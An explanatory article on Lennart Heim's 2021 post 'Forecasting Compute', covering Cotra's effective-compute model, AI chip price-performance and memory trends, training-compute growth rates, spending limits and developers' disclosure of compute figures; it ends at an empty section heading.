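# Lennart Heim's "Forecasting Compute" and its open questions on AI hardware trends

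## What Heim wrote, and the model behind it

"Forecasting Compute" is a post about how much computing power developers will be able to use to train AI over the coming decades. Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer by training, published it on 1 October 2021 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It is the second part of his four-part series *Transformative AI and Compute*.

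A computer trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers until the outputs fit the data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the network's training compute, or compute for short. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, according to the estimate in part 4 of the series. Heim counts only the final training run, which produces the finished model, and excludes earlier experiments.

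Forecasters like compute because they can measure it, while nobody has a good unit for the quality of data or algorithms. A compute forecast can also serve as a rough forecast of when transformative AI could arrive, but this depends heavily on the assumption that more compute reliably brings more capable systems. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

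Heim wrote the series during a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and spent about 300 hours on it. Part 1 explains what compute is and how training runs have grown, part 3 discusses compute as a tool for governments, and part 4 contains the appendices. Heim called the work a "research trial", a test of whether the subject was a good fit, and expressed more confidence about hardware engineering than about what hardware trends mean for AI. Part 2 examines the components of somebody else's forecast and lists ideas for improving them, but doesn't include a forecast of Heim's own.

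### Cotra's model

Heim examines the forecast in Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the probability that some developer could afford the compute to train a transformative model by a given year. This requires estimating how much compute such a model needs and how much a developer can get.

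To estimate how much computation would be needed, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, laid out her six answers, the "biological anchors", in a 2022 explainer. The smallest is based on the computation a single brain performs from birth to age 32, and the largest on all the computation in nervous systems since neurons first evolved. Cotra expressed each answer as the computation required using 2020 algorithms.

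The supply side is a product of three factors, and the product has a name, effective compute:

effective compute in year Y = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar gives a number of operations. Multiplying that number by the algorithmic gain gives effective compute, the equivalent number of operations with 2020 methods. If the methods of year Y reach the same result with a quarter of the operations that 2020 methods need, the gain is 4 and each FLOP counts as four. Supply and need are then in the same unit, so Cotra can compare them directly. The probability for year Y is the probability that the need is no larger than that year's effective compute.

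Suppose, to use invented numbers, that over some years the price of a FLOP halves, the largest budget triples, and algorithms become twice as efficient. The largest budget then buys six times as many operations, and each operation does twice the work, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Because the factors multiply, their rates of doubling add. If FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, spending every two, and algorithmic efficiency every six, effective compute doubles once a year (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 1).

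To estimate FLOP per dollar, Heim suggests using the rental price of cloud computers as a rough guide, since it already includes electricity and upkeep, though it also includes the provider's profit. A chip with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second might rent for $2 an hour. No real workload keeps a chip at its peak, and Cotra assumes that training achieves about a third of it (engineers call this share utilisation). The chip then performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ an hour, which works out to 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

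None of the factors grows forever in the model. Heim describes all three as logistic curves, whose general form is

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The curve grows almost exactly exponentially at the rate k long before the midpoint m, and flattens out just below the ceiling L long after it. Each factor therefore needs two guesses, its current growth rate and its ceiling, and only the growth rate can be seen in past data. The ceilings matter a great deal for the later decades, because once all three factors have flattened, effective compute has too. If the model actually needs more compute than that, it never becomes affordable.

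Multiplying the three curves also assumes that the factors are independent, so that faster growth in one doesn't affect the other two. But heavy spending can make chips cheaper, as mass production did for solar panels, and Heim asks whether compute hardware has a similar learning curve. Engineers increasingly design chips and algorithms together, so some gains count as both hardware and algorithmic progress. AI might also speed up research on both. Two later models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, keep Cotra's method for estimating how much compute is needed but add this last effect, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In both models, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in hardware and software research, which makes the forecast dates earlier.

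Cotra acknowledged that the supply side of her model was unfinished. She had spent relatively little time on it and had put most of her effort into the anchors, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). She wrote that she considered her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. In a 2021 podcast she said she would be very excited to see someone work out where hardware progress will stop. Heim, who knew hardware, set out to fill this gap.

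### Logic, memory and interconnect

Compute is a quantity of operations, not a speed. Heim compares it to a distance. Finding the quickest route from A to B may take ten million operations, just as a journey may be a hundred kilometres long. How long either takes depends on speed, which for a computer is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Researchers also measure compute in petaflop/s-days. This unit sounds like a speed, but it is the number of operations performed in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹.

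What sets the speed in practice? Heim's picture of a computer has three parts. The logic does the arithmetic, the memory holds the data and the results, and the interconnect carries information back and forth between them. (Heim uses "interconnect" for all such movement of data. More commonly the word means only the links between chips and between machines, and the flow between a chip's own memory and its arithmetic units goes by the name of memory bandwidth.)

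A chip can work only as fast as its slowest part allows. If its logic can perform 100 operations a second, each on one fresh number, but memory delivers only 30 numbers a second, the chip performs 30 operations a second and its utilisation is 30%. Doubling the logic raises the advertised peak to 200, but the chip still performs 30. Doubling the flow of data raises that to 60. Heim thought in 2021 that AI hardware was in roughly this position, with more arithmetic capacity than memory and interconnect could feed, so faster data movement alone would bring large gains. The same problem limits the gains from adding chips, because they have to exchange results, so ten chips do less than ten times the work of one.

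This is why Heim distrusts peak FLOP/s per dollar, the standard measure of hardware progress. It accounts only for a chip's logic and its price.

### The questions Heim left open

Part 2 raises questions as it goes along and sends the reader to Appendix A, in part 4, for the full list. Heim warns there that the list is "not a research agenda or anything close to it". It is a notebook of several dozen items, some specific and some idle curiosity, with a star beside those that seemed more important. Four stars fall under prices and hardware:

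- **How does the growth of training compute split between higher spending and better chips?** Heim's initial guess was that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
- **Which new computing paradigms deserve watching, and in what order?** Heim's examples include optical computing, which works with light, in-memory computing, which does the arithmetic where the data already sit, and chips stacked in three dimensions. In part 1 Heim doubted that alternatives to digital computing, such as quantum computing, would matter for AI within ten years.
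- **Which metrics tell us most about hardware?** One candidate is the time that a machine takes to train a standard model, which hardware makers publish through the industry project MLCommons. Such a time already includes the delays from memory and communication that peak FLOP/s leaves out. Heim wonders about combining it with price.
- **Can narrow AI speed up the design of AI chips, and so feed back into its own progress?** Heim had in mind tasks such as deciding where each component sits on a chip and how the wires run, and cites a 2021 paper by Mirhoseini and colleagues on the placement of components.

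The split between spending and chips affects a forecast most directly, because budgets can't grow forever. Suppose training compute grows tenfold every few years and budgets can rise by a factor of 100 before they hit an economic limit. The past compute curve would look the same whether the growth came from spending alone or partly from better chips. If spending accounts for all of it, budgets reach the limit after two more tenfold increases in compute. If spending only doubles each time and better chips supply the remaining factor of five, budgets reach the limit after between six and seven increases.

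The unstarred questions include why nobody had yet built an AI chip as specialised as Bitcoin-mining chips, whether developers could spread one training run over several data centres, and what share of the cost of compute goes to energy and engineers.

### Who publishes the numbers

Heim thought that much of this was hard to answer because of a lack of data. Most publications did not give the compute behind their models, let alone the cost. In part 2, Heim therefore asked AI researchers to publish details of every final training run, and preferably of the development work too. These details were the number of operations, the number format, the type and number of chips and the network between them, ideally the utilisation, the software, and roughly what the compute cost. The number format matters because a 16-bit number is quicker to process and move than a 32-bit one. A software plug-in could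 record most of this information automatically, and the big conferences could require it for publication.

Heim accepts that an error of less than a factor of ten does little harm to a trend over many years. But outsiders have had to reconstruct the figures by different methods, from the size of the model in one case and from chips and training time in another. The second method requires them to guess the utilisation. A thousand of the chips from the rental example, running for 30 days, perform 2.6 × 10²³ operations at a utilisation of one third and 3.9 × 10²³ at one half. An estimate of total operations also doesn't show whether a developer bought more chips or better ones.

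Five years later, the leading developers have mostly not done so. The most recent systematic count, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Nine of its 100 indicators concern compute: the number of operations in the final training run, the number including research and development, the length of the run, the hardware, the compute provider, energy use, water use, carbon emissions, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

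| Company and flagship model | Compute indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 4 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), OpenAI (o3), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3) | 0 |

The single point in the fourth row is for naming the provider of the computers. IBM and Writer disclosed both the compute of the final run and the cost of the model, and no other company disclosed either. Neither works near the frontier. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, of which the final pretraining run took $2 million, so counting only final runs can leave out most of the cost. The developers of the models that probably used the most compute, going by Epoch AI's estimates, revealed the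 least. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee disclosure about compute either, as the scores of Meta and Alibaba show. Two items on Heim's list, utilisation and the number format in training, have no indicator of their own, so even a developer with a perfect score might not have disclosed everything he asked for.

The count covers only models that were flagships in May 2025, so it leaves out those from 2026. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers had rewritten most of their indicators and made several stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) and withheld the figure a year later. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies that have invested heavily in computing now regard the details as a competitive advantage. If so, asking them for the figures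 will achieve little, and anyone who wants to separate the effect of higher spending from that of better chips at the frontier has to rely on outside estimates of both.

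## The price of computation: chips, memory and new kinds of hardware

A dollar buys more computation if chips get faster at the same price, or if chips of the same speed get cheaper. In part 2 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim argues that Moore's law is a poor guide to AI hardware. The law describes only the number of transistors on a chip, although people often take it to cover both speed and price, and so assume that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. Designers can use additional transistors for more memory or more processing cores, but neither makes every program run faster.

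For a long time the distinction hardly mattered, because smaller transistors also switched faster. At its peak, the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, improved by 48% a year. Switching speeds stopped improving around 2004, and between 2008 and 2013 CPUs improved by only 8% a year, according to Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). Over ten years, the slower rate produces a twofold improvement instead of a fiftyfold one. AI avoided most of this slowdown because researchers had moved to a different kind of chip.

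### From general-purpose to specialised chips

Heim arranges chips on a range from flexible to efficient. CPUs sit at the flexible end. Graphics processing units (GPUs) come next. Engineers designed them to draw images, which means multiplying large grids of numbers whose parts the chip can compute independently, and training a neural network consists mostly of the same operation. A typical GPU runs at a third of a CPU's clock frequency but does about 100 times as many calculations in each cycle. In 2017 Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, put the speed-up at more than 35-fold for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the switch to GPUs in 2012. At the efficient end are ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which do one job. Bitcoin miners all use them, because mining repeats a single function, SHA-256, endlessly. (Heim's post names an older function, SHA-1, by mistake.)

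In Thompson and Spanuth's analysis, whether an application gets its own chip depends on volume. A specialised chip has high fixed costs, about $80 million at the leading edge in 2018, which its maker has to spread over every unit. It also competes with general-purpose chips, which improve every year. When CPUs improved by 48% a year, a chip that was twice as fast as a CPU paid off only if its maker built about a million. At 8% a year, 81,000 are enough. For a chip that is a hundred times as fast, the threshold drops from 83,000 to 15,000. Applications with enough demand and suitable calculations therefore move to specialised chips, which Thompson and Spanuth call the "fast lane", and the rest stay on CPUs. Heim concluded that forecasters should assume AI is in the fast lane.

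Thompson and Spanuth assume that specialised and general-purpose chips use the same production technology, so an end to miniaturisation would slow improvement in both. They also found that factory costs had grown faster than the market, and that the number of companies with a leading-edge factory had fallen from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s.

### Better first, cheaper later

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, which is about 32% a year, and level off by 2100 after a gain of six orders of magnitude. That is half as many orders of magnitude as in the 60 years before. Heim also reports her list of gains that could plausibly arrive within about 20 years:

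- more efficient transistors: a factor of 3
- chip designs for deep learning, with shorter numbers and faster data movement: 6
- chipmakers recovering their research costs over a longer period: 2
- buyers using each chip for longer before it becomes obsolete: 2
- larger production runs, more specialisation and finer optimisation: 2

The product is 144 over 20 years, or about 28% growth a year. Her main assumption, a doubling every 2.5 years, would give 256, so the list falls somewhat short of it.

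The last three factors make up Heim's claim that hardware will "first get better and then get cheaper". While chips improve quickly, a new model is obsolete within a few years, and its price has to cover the research in that time. Once improvement slows, makers and buyers can spread their costs over more years. A forecaster who expects technical progress to stall should therefore still expect prices to fall for a while. Electricity could eventually become the largest cost, but in 2021 it was only about $6,800 a year by Heim's calculation, against a purchase price of $200,000 to $300,000. The footnote gives these figures for one Nvidia A100, but they are for a machine containing eight. Since both figures are for the same machine, a year's electricity still comes to 2–3% of the purchase price.

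Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, provides a check on Cotra's rate. It puts the growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 types of chip up to the end of 2025. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doubling a chip's speed only by halving the length of its numbers leaves its measured performance unchanged.

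Performance per dollar rose by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation in the data. Because the series is so short, the estimate of overall growth depends on how the trend is fitted. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. A longer comparison supports the estimate, since Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which is also close to 50% a year.

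Earlier studies found slower growth, but they counted only 32-bit arithmetic. *Trends in GPU price performance*, a 2022 study of 470 GPUs, found a doubling about every 2.5 years, the same as Cotra's rate. One of its authors later wrote that 32-bit speed was the wrong measure for modern machine learning. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, covers 47 chips used for AI. It found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, and that using shorter numbers brought large additional gains. With circuits built for matrix multiplication, the same chip was on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with ordinary 32-bit ones, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Developers can't repeat this gain indefinitely, because numbers can only be shortened so far.

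| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (transistors per chip) | 41% | 2 years |
| Cotra, main assumption (FLOP per dollar) | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Cotra, list of gains over 20 years | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips to 2023 (32-bit only) | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

Cotra's rate now looks somewhat too low. Over five years, her 32% a year multiplies performance per dollar by 4, while Epoch's 49% multiplies it by about 7. Heim's guess that AI hardware was outpacing Moore's law is probably right too, but the Moore's law rate of 41% lies inside Epoch's interval. The comparison with Cotra is also inexact, because Epoch uses peak speeds and the purchase price of the bare chip, while Cotra wanted the cost of computation in real training runs.

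The same data show that hardware is still in the "better" phase. A GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did, adjusted for inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful. The price of the H100, the GPU buyers spent the most on in 2023 and 2024, fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 over three years. Epoch holds the price of every other chip constant, so it can't detect later discounts, but the data show nothing like the price falls Heim expected from a mature technology.

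### Why peak speed misleads

All these figures are based on peak speed, which a chip reaches only if its memory delivers numbers fast enough. Dividing peak speed by memory bandwidth gives the number of operations the chip must perform on each byte it fetches to run at that speed. An A100 performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and moves about 2 terabytes per second, so it needs about 156 operations per byte. (Part 4 of *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the bandwidth as 2 gigabytes per second, an error that a reader corrected in the comments.) The newer H100, with 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations and 3.35 terabytes per second, needs about 295, because arithmetic speed tripled between the two chips while bandwidth rose by about two thirds.

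Whether a program can supply that much work depends on how often it reuses each number. Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes n³ multiply-and-add steps, and the chip has to read two matrices and write one, or 3n² numbers in total. That makes n/3 steps for each number moved, so larger matrices give the chip more work per number. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that an H100 needs 299 steps per byte when it works with 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each. The matrices therefore have to be about 900 numbers wide. If they are much smaller, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time.

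Heim called this surplus of arithmetic capacity a "processing overhang", and the long-term trends support him. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every four years.

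The overhang is much worse when a language model answers users than when it is in training. Training processes many tokens (word fragments) at once and can reuse each weight (one of the model's internal numbers) for all of them. A model writing an answer produces one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each one. With a single user, the chip does roughly one multiply-and-add per weight it reads, so an H100 working with 8-bit weights would have to serve about 300 users at once to run at full speed. Peak FLOP/s per dollar is therefore a bad measure of the cost of using a model, though a tolerable one for training.

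### Spreading one run over many chips

Large training runs divide work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results. Dividing the work increases the amount of data they must move. If a matrix multiplication is pictured as a block, its volume represents the arithmetic and its surface area represents the data to move. Cutting a cube into eight smaller cubes leaves the total volume unchanged but doubles the total surface area. Developers can make the blocks larger by processing more text in each update of the model, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text adds little.

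Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month training run can get before utilisation falls. With H100s and ordinary networks, utilisation starts to drop noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time of their paper. The threshold is slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its arithmetic is slower relative to its network.

In their model, delays also set an absolute limit on the size of a training run. Suppose a network has 100 blocks of layers, and each update requires four multiplications per block, one after another. If each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the exchange of results, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per update, that is at most about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter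 (another name for a weight), this is enough for a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total. More chips wouldn't raise this limit, because the steps have to happen in sequence.

I would put more trust in the mechanism than in the numbers.

The results depend on the square of several uncertain quantities. If developers can increase the batch size as quickly as one study by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests, the threshold for good utilisation rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Better networks raise it less. Connecting every chip at the speed now available only within one machine raises it to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and also cutting all delays to a tenth raises it to 5 × 10³¹. Developers may run out of money before they reach these limits. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost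 more than a trillion dollars.

Reports from 2026 suggest that communication limits training speed well below these thresholds. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open language model, on up to 4,096 GPUs of a Swiss supercomputer. Once the software ran correctly and stably, communication became the main bottleneck, ahead of peak arithmetic speed. The engineers eased it by merging many small exchanges into fewer large ones. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes a similar pattern in production clusters, where training speeds up well across a few machines but levels off as more are added. Neither report contradicts the model, which assumes that chips never fail and networks run at constant speed.

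### The price of memory

Chipmakers have responded to the overhang by attaching more and faster memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Ma and Patterson list the number of stacks per GPU and the maximum speed per stack for each memory generation. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of 2.3 terabytes per second for the A100, 4.1 for the H100, 10 for Blackwell and 16 for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation. Actual chips can run below these limits, but the limits rise sevenfold between the memory generations of 2019 and 2026. That is a doubling about every 2.5 years, faster than the four-year doubling time that Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos measured up to 2023.

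High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is expensive, and its price rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to manufacture. Ordinary memory became much cheaper over a similar period. In 2026 unexpected demand drove up the prices of all kinds of memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, had already limited the production of AI chips in 2025, while the processors themselves had not.

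This complicates Heim's forecast, because one of the main components of an AI chip has been getting better and more expensive at the same time. Epoch's 49% figure only runs through 2025, so it doesn't yet include the 2026 price surge.

### Where are the AI chips like Bitcoin's?

Heim thought the AI market was easily large enough to support ASICs. He attributed their absence to AI having no single fixed function, as Bitcoin mining does. He saw Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), a chip for neural networks, as a step toward an ASIC for AI.

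Such chips are now a large business. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equalled that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. In Epoch AI's price data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times. But Google and Amazon get their chips at close to production cost, whereas the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's high profit margin, so these figures don't isolate the advantage that comes from specialisation.

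Thompson and Spanuth's thresholds help explain why so few companies have managed this. A new AI chip has to compete with GPUs whose performance per dollar grows by almost half each year, about as fast as CPUs improved at their peak. At that pace, a chip with a twofold advantage needed sales of about a million units. This is only a rough guide, because their calculation was about CPUs and used costs from 2018. Google reaches that volume in months, but a start-up would struggle to reach it.

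TPUs and Trainium still run many kinds of neural network. Heim also asked about hardware for a single design, the transformer, on which today's language models are based. According to Ma and Patterson of Google, as of January 2026 no GPU or TPU was built solely to run language models, let alone one type of them. A specialized chip can become less suitable as models change. Cerebras and Groq put all of a chip's memory next to its arithmetic units, which made it very fast but limited how much memory would fit. Language models soon outgrew that memory, and both companies had to add external memory. Hardware needs are still changing. Models that reason at length before answering need more memory, while models that generate a whole passage at once and then refine it mainly need more arithmetic.

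### In-memory, optical and quantum computing

Of the new approaches on Heim's list, in-memory computing addresses the overhang most directly, because it puts small processors into the memory chips. It can deliver 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but Ma and Patterson consider it a poor fit for language models in data centres. Programmers would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate, and processors made with memory technology are slow and have a tight heat limit. Ma and Patterson prefer to keep processor and memory on separate chips and move them closer together, for example by stacking one on the other. This gives 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces hundreds of times larger, but a stack is difficult to cool. In-memory computing may still prove practical on phones, which run smaller models for one user.

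In part 1 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim expressed doubts about the prospects of quantum computing and other non-digital hardware until about 2031. Halfway through that period, the market gives no reason to question those doubts. All 24 chips in Epoch AI's price data are digital, and none is an optical, quantum or neuromorphic processor (one that imitates nerve cells). Sales data wouldn't show a promising prototype, but to prove Heim wrong, a new kind of hardware would have to go from prototype to mass production within five years while competing with digital chips whose performance per dollar doubles at least every two years.

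## Spending and the growth of training runs

The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown by about half each year, while training runs have grown several times faster. Developers have made up the difference by spending more. How long they can keep doing so depends on how fast training runs grow, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of three.

### How fast training runs grow

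The best-known estimate in 2021 came from *AI and Compute* (2018), in which Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI tracked the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018. They found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. In part 1 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim presented an updated dataset of 57 models from 1957 to mid-2021. Since 2012, compute in this dataset had doubled every 6.2 months, or grown 3.8-fold a year.

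The two datasets show nearly the same trend in the early years. For the period up to December 2017, Heim got a doubling time of 3.6 months. The datasets differ because of 28 newer models, of which only three (AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3) used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that held the record in the 2018 analysis. Heim included models that were important, widely cited or record-breaking on a benchmark, whatever their size. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was groundbreaking but needed comparatively little compute. Including such models flattens the trend even if the largest runs keep growing.

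Growth in the largest training runs also seemed to stall. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov found that the record for training compute less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the earlier trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

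A single bad data point may explain part of this stall. Amodei and Hernandez estimated that training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. But Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about 1,400 times as much as AlexNet. If the lower figure is right, the record at the end of 2017 belonged to Google's translation system GNMT, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Compute still grew 14,000-fold in the four years from AlexNet to GNMT, doubling every 3.5 months. Growth then slowed a lot but didn't stop, and GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as GNMT less than four years later.

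In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) addressed the selection problem by collecting 123 milestone systems and tentatively dividing them into a Pre Deep Learning Era, a Deep Learning Era and a Large-Scale Era. The split matters because compute jumps when companies start training models with far more of it than earlier ones used, and a single trend line through the old and new models can then rise faster than the trend within either group.

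Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. It counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest models of any kind when it came out. For all 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI reports annual growth of 4.4-fold in its headline and 4.7-fold in its regression. Publication date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of training compute across this larger group, because small and large models come out at the same time.

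| Estimate | Models counted | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2012–2018 | Largest runs | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Heim, 2012–2017 | Important systems | 3.6 months | 10× |
| Heim, 2012–mid-2021 | Important systems | 6.2 months | 3.8× |
| Epoch AI, 2010–2025 | All notable models | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Epoch AI, since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

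So the step from 3.8 to 5 is no evidence that growth sped up after 2021, because the estimates count different models.

The evidence for the fivefold trend is also much stronger up to early 2025 than after it. The largest known training run is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the trend rate, the record in December 2026 would be almost ten times as high. Companies disclose so little that outsiders can't tell whether anyone has reached that level. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

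### More money or better chips?

One of Heim's starred questions was how much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending and how much from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 76% of the growth (log 3.5 / log 5.2), or roughly three of every four doublings of compute.

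The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, but older data give nearly the same split. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the estimated costs of 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 grew by half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. Compared with 4.4-fold growth in compute, that makes spending's share 78%. The true cost of any one system could be several times higher or lower, but an error that affects all of them by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

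In part 2 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim argued against crediting spending with all the growth that Moore's law couldn't explain, because the law misses gains such as the switch from CPUs to GPUs. That is a fair point about 2012. But Ryan Carey and others were right to argue, as early as 2018, that compute was growing far too fast for hardware to be the main cause.

A developer who uses the same chips for twice as long pays twice as much, so spending on training depends on the length of runs as well as the chips used. Epoch AI found from 38 models that training runs of frontier language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. The 3.5-fold annual growth in cost is therefore the product of a factor of 1.4 for longer runs and 2.5 for more, or more expensive, chips.

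### The 1% ceiling

If training runs grow mostly because budgets do, their growth has to slow when budget growth slows. Cotra based her spending limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost around 0.5% of US GDP for about four years. She expected AI to be worth more, economically and strategically, so she capped spending on a final training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, or about $300 billion today. According to Heim, the most expensive run in a published paper when she wrote was AlphaStar's, at roughly $1 million.

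Several people expected the growth in spending to end soon. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Carey extended the trend to the same limit of 1% of GDP and concluded that it could last another 3.5 to 10 years, until between late 2021 and 2028. In 2020, Neil Thompson and colleagues called the growth "economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable". Lohn and Musser wrote in *AI and Compute* (2022), which shares its title with the OpenAI analysis, that the rate of growth could not last long. Heim returned to the subject in the 2023 post *This can't go on(?)*. Fortune reported in 2024 that Heim had warned that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could theoretically exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s.

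The forecasters were right that the pace they were looking at would not last. If compute had kept growing 11.5-fold a year from AlexNet onwards, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used about 1.8 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 35,000 times as much as Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, it would have cost $17 trillion.

But the fast early growth had ended by about 2020, when the largest runs still cost millions of dollars, so it didn't end because spending reached Cotra's limit. Even Grok 4, five years later, cost only $490 million by Epoch AI's estimate, about a six-hundredth of that limit. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of H100 time by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and a second calculation from the purchase price of the chips and the cost of electricity gave the same result. The number of hours rests on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be quite different.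 Carey's mechanism therefore remains untested, and so does Thompson's claim about economics as it applies to the slower trend of recent years.

At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of the largest run would rise from $490 million in July 2025 to $300 billion, or 1% of GDP, in autumn 2030. If the largest run today costs $1 billion instead, the cost would reach that level in about four and a half years, in mid-2031. A tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date by less than two years. Growing from 1% of GDP to all of it would take only another 3.7 years, which is how Heim gets the mid-2030s. Nobody expects that to happen, but the calculation gives a rough date for the end of the current trend.

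Developers' ability to pay for the next few years of growth has improved in 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year to $105 billion a year between January and August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's construction plans as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts the financing limit at about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, the essay estimates, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's increase in compute.

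### One run and a whole company's budget

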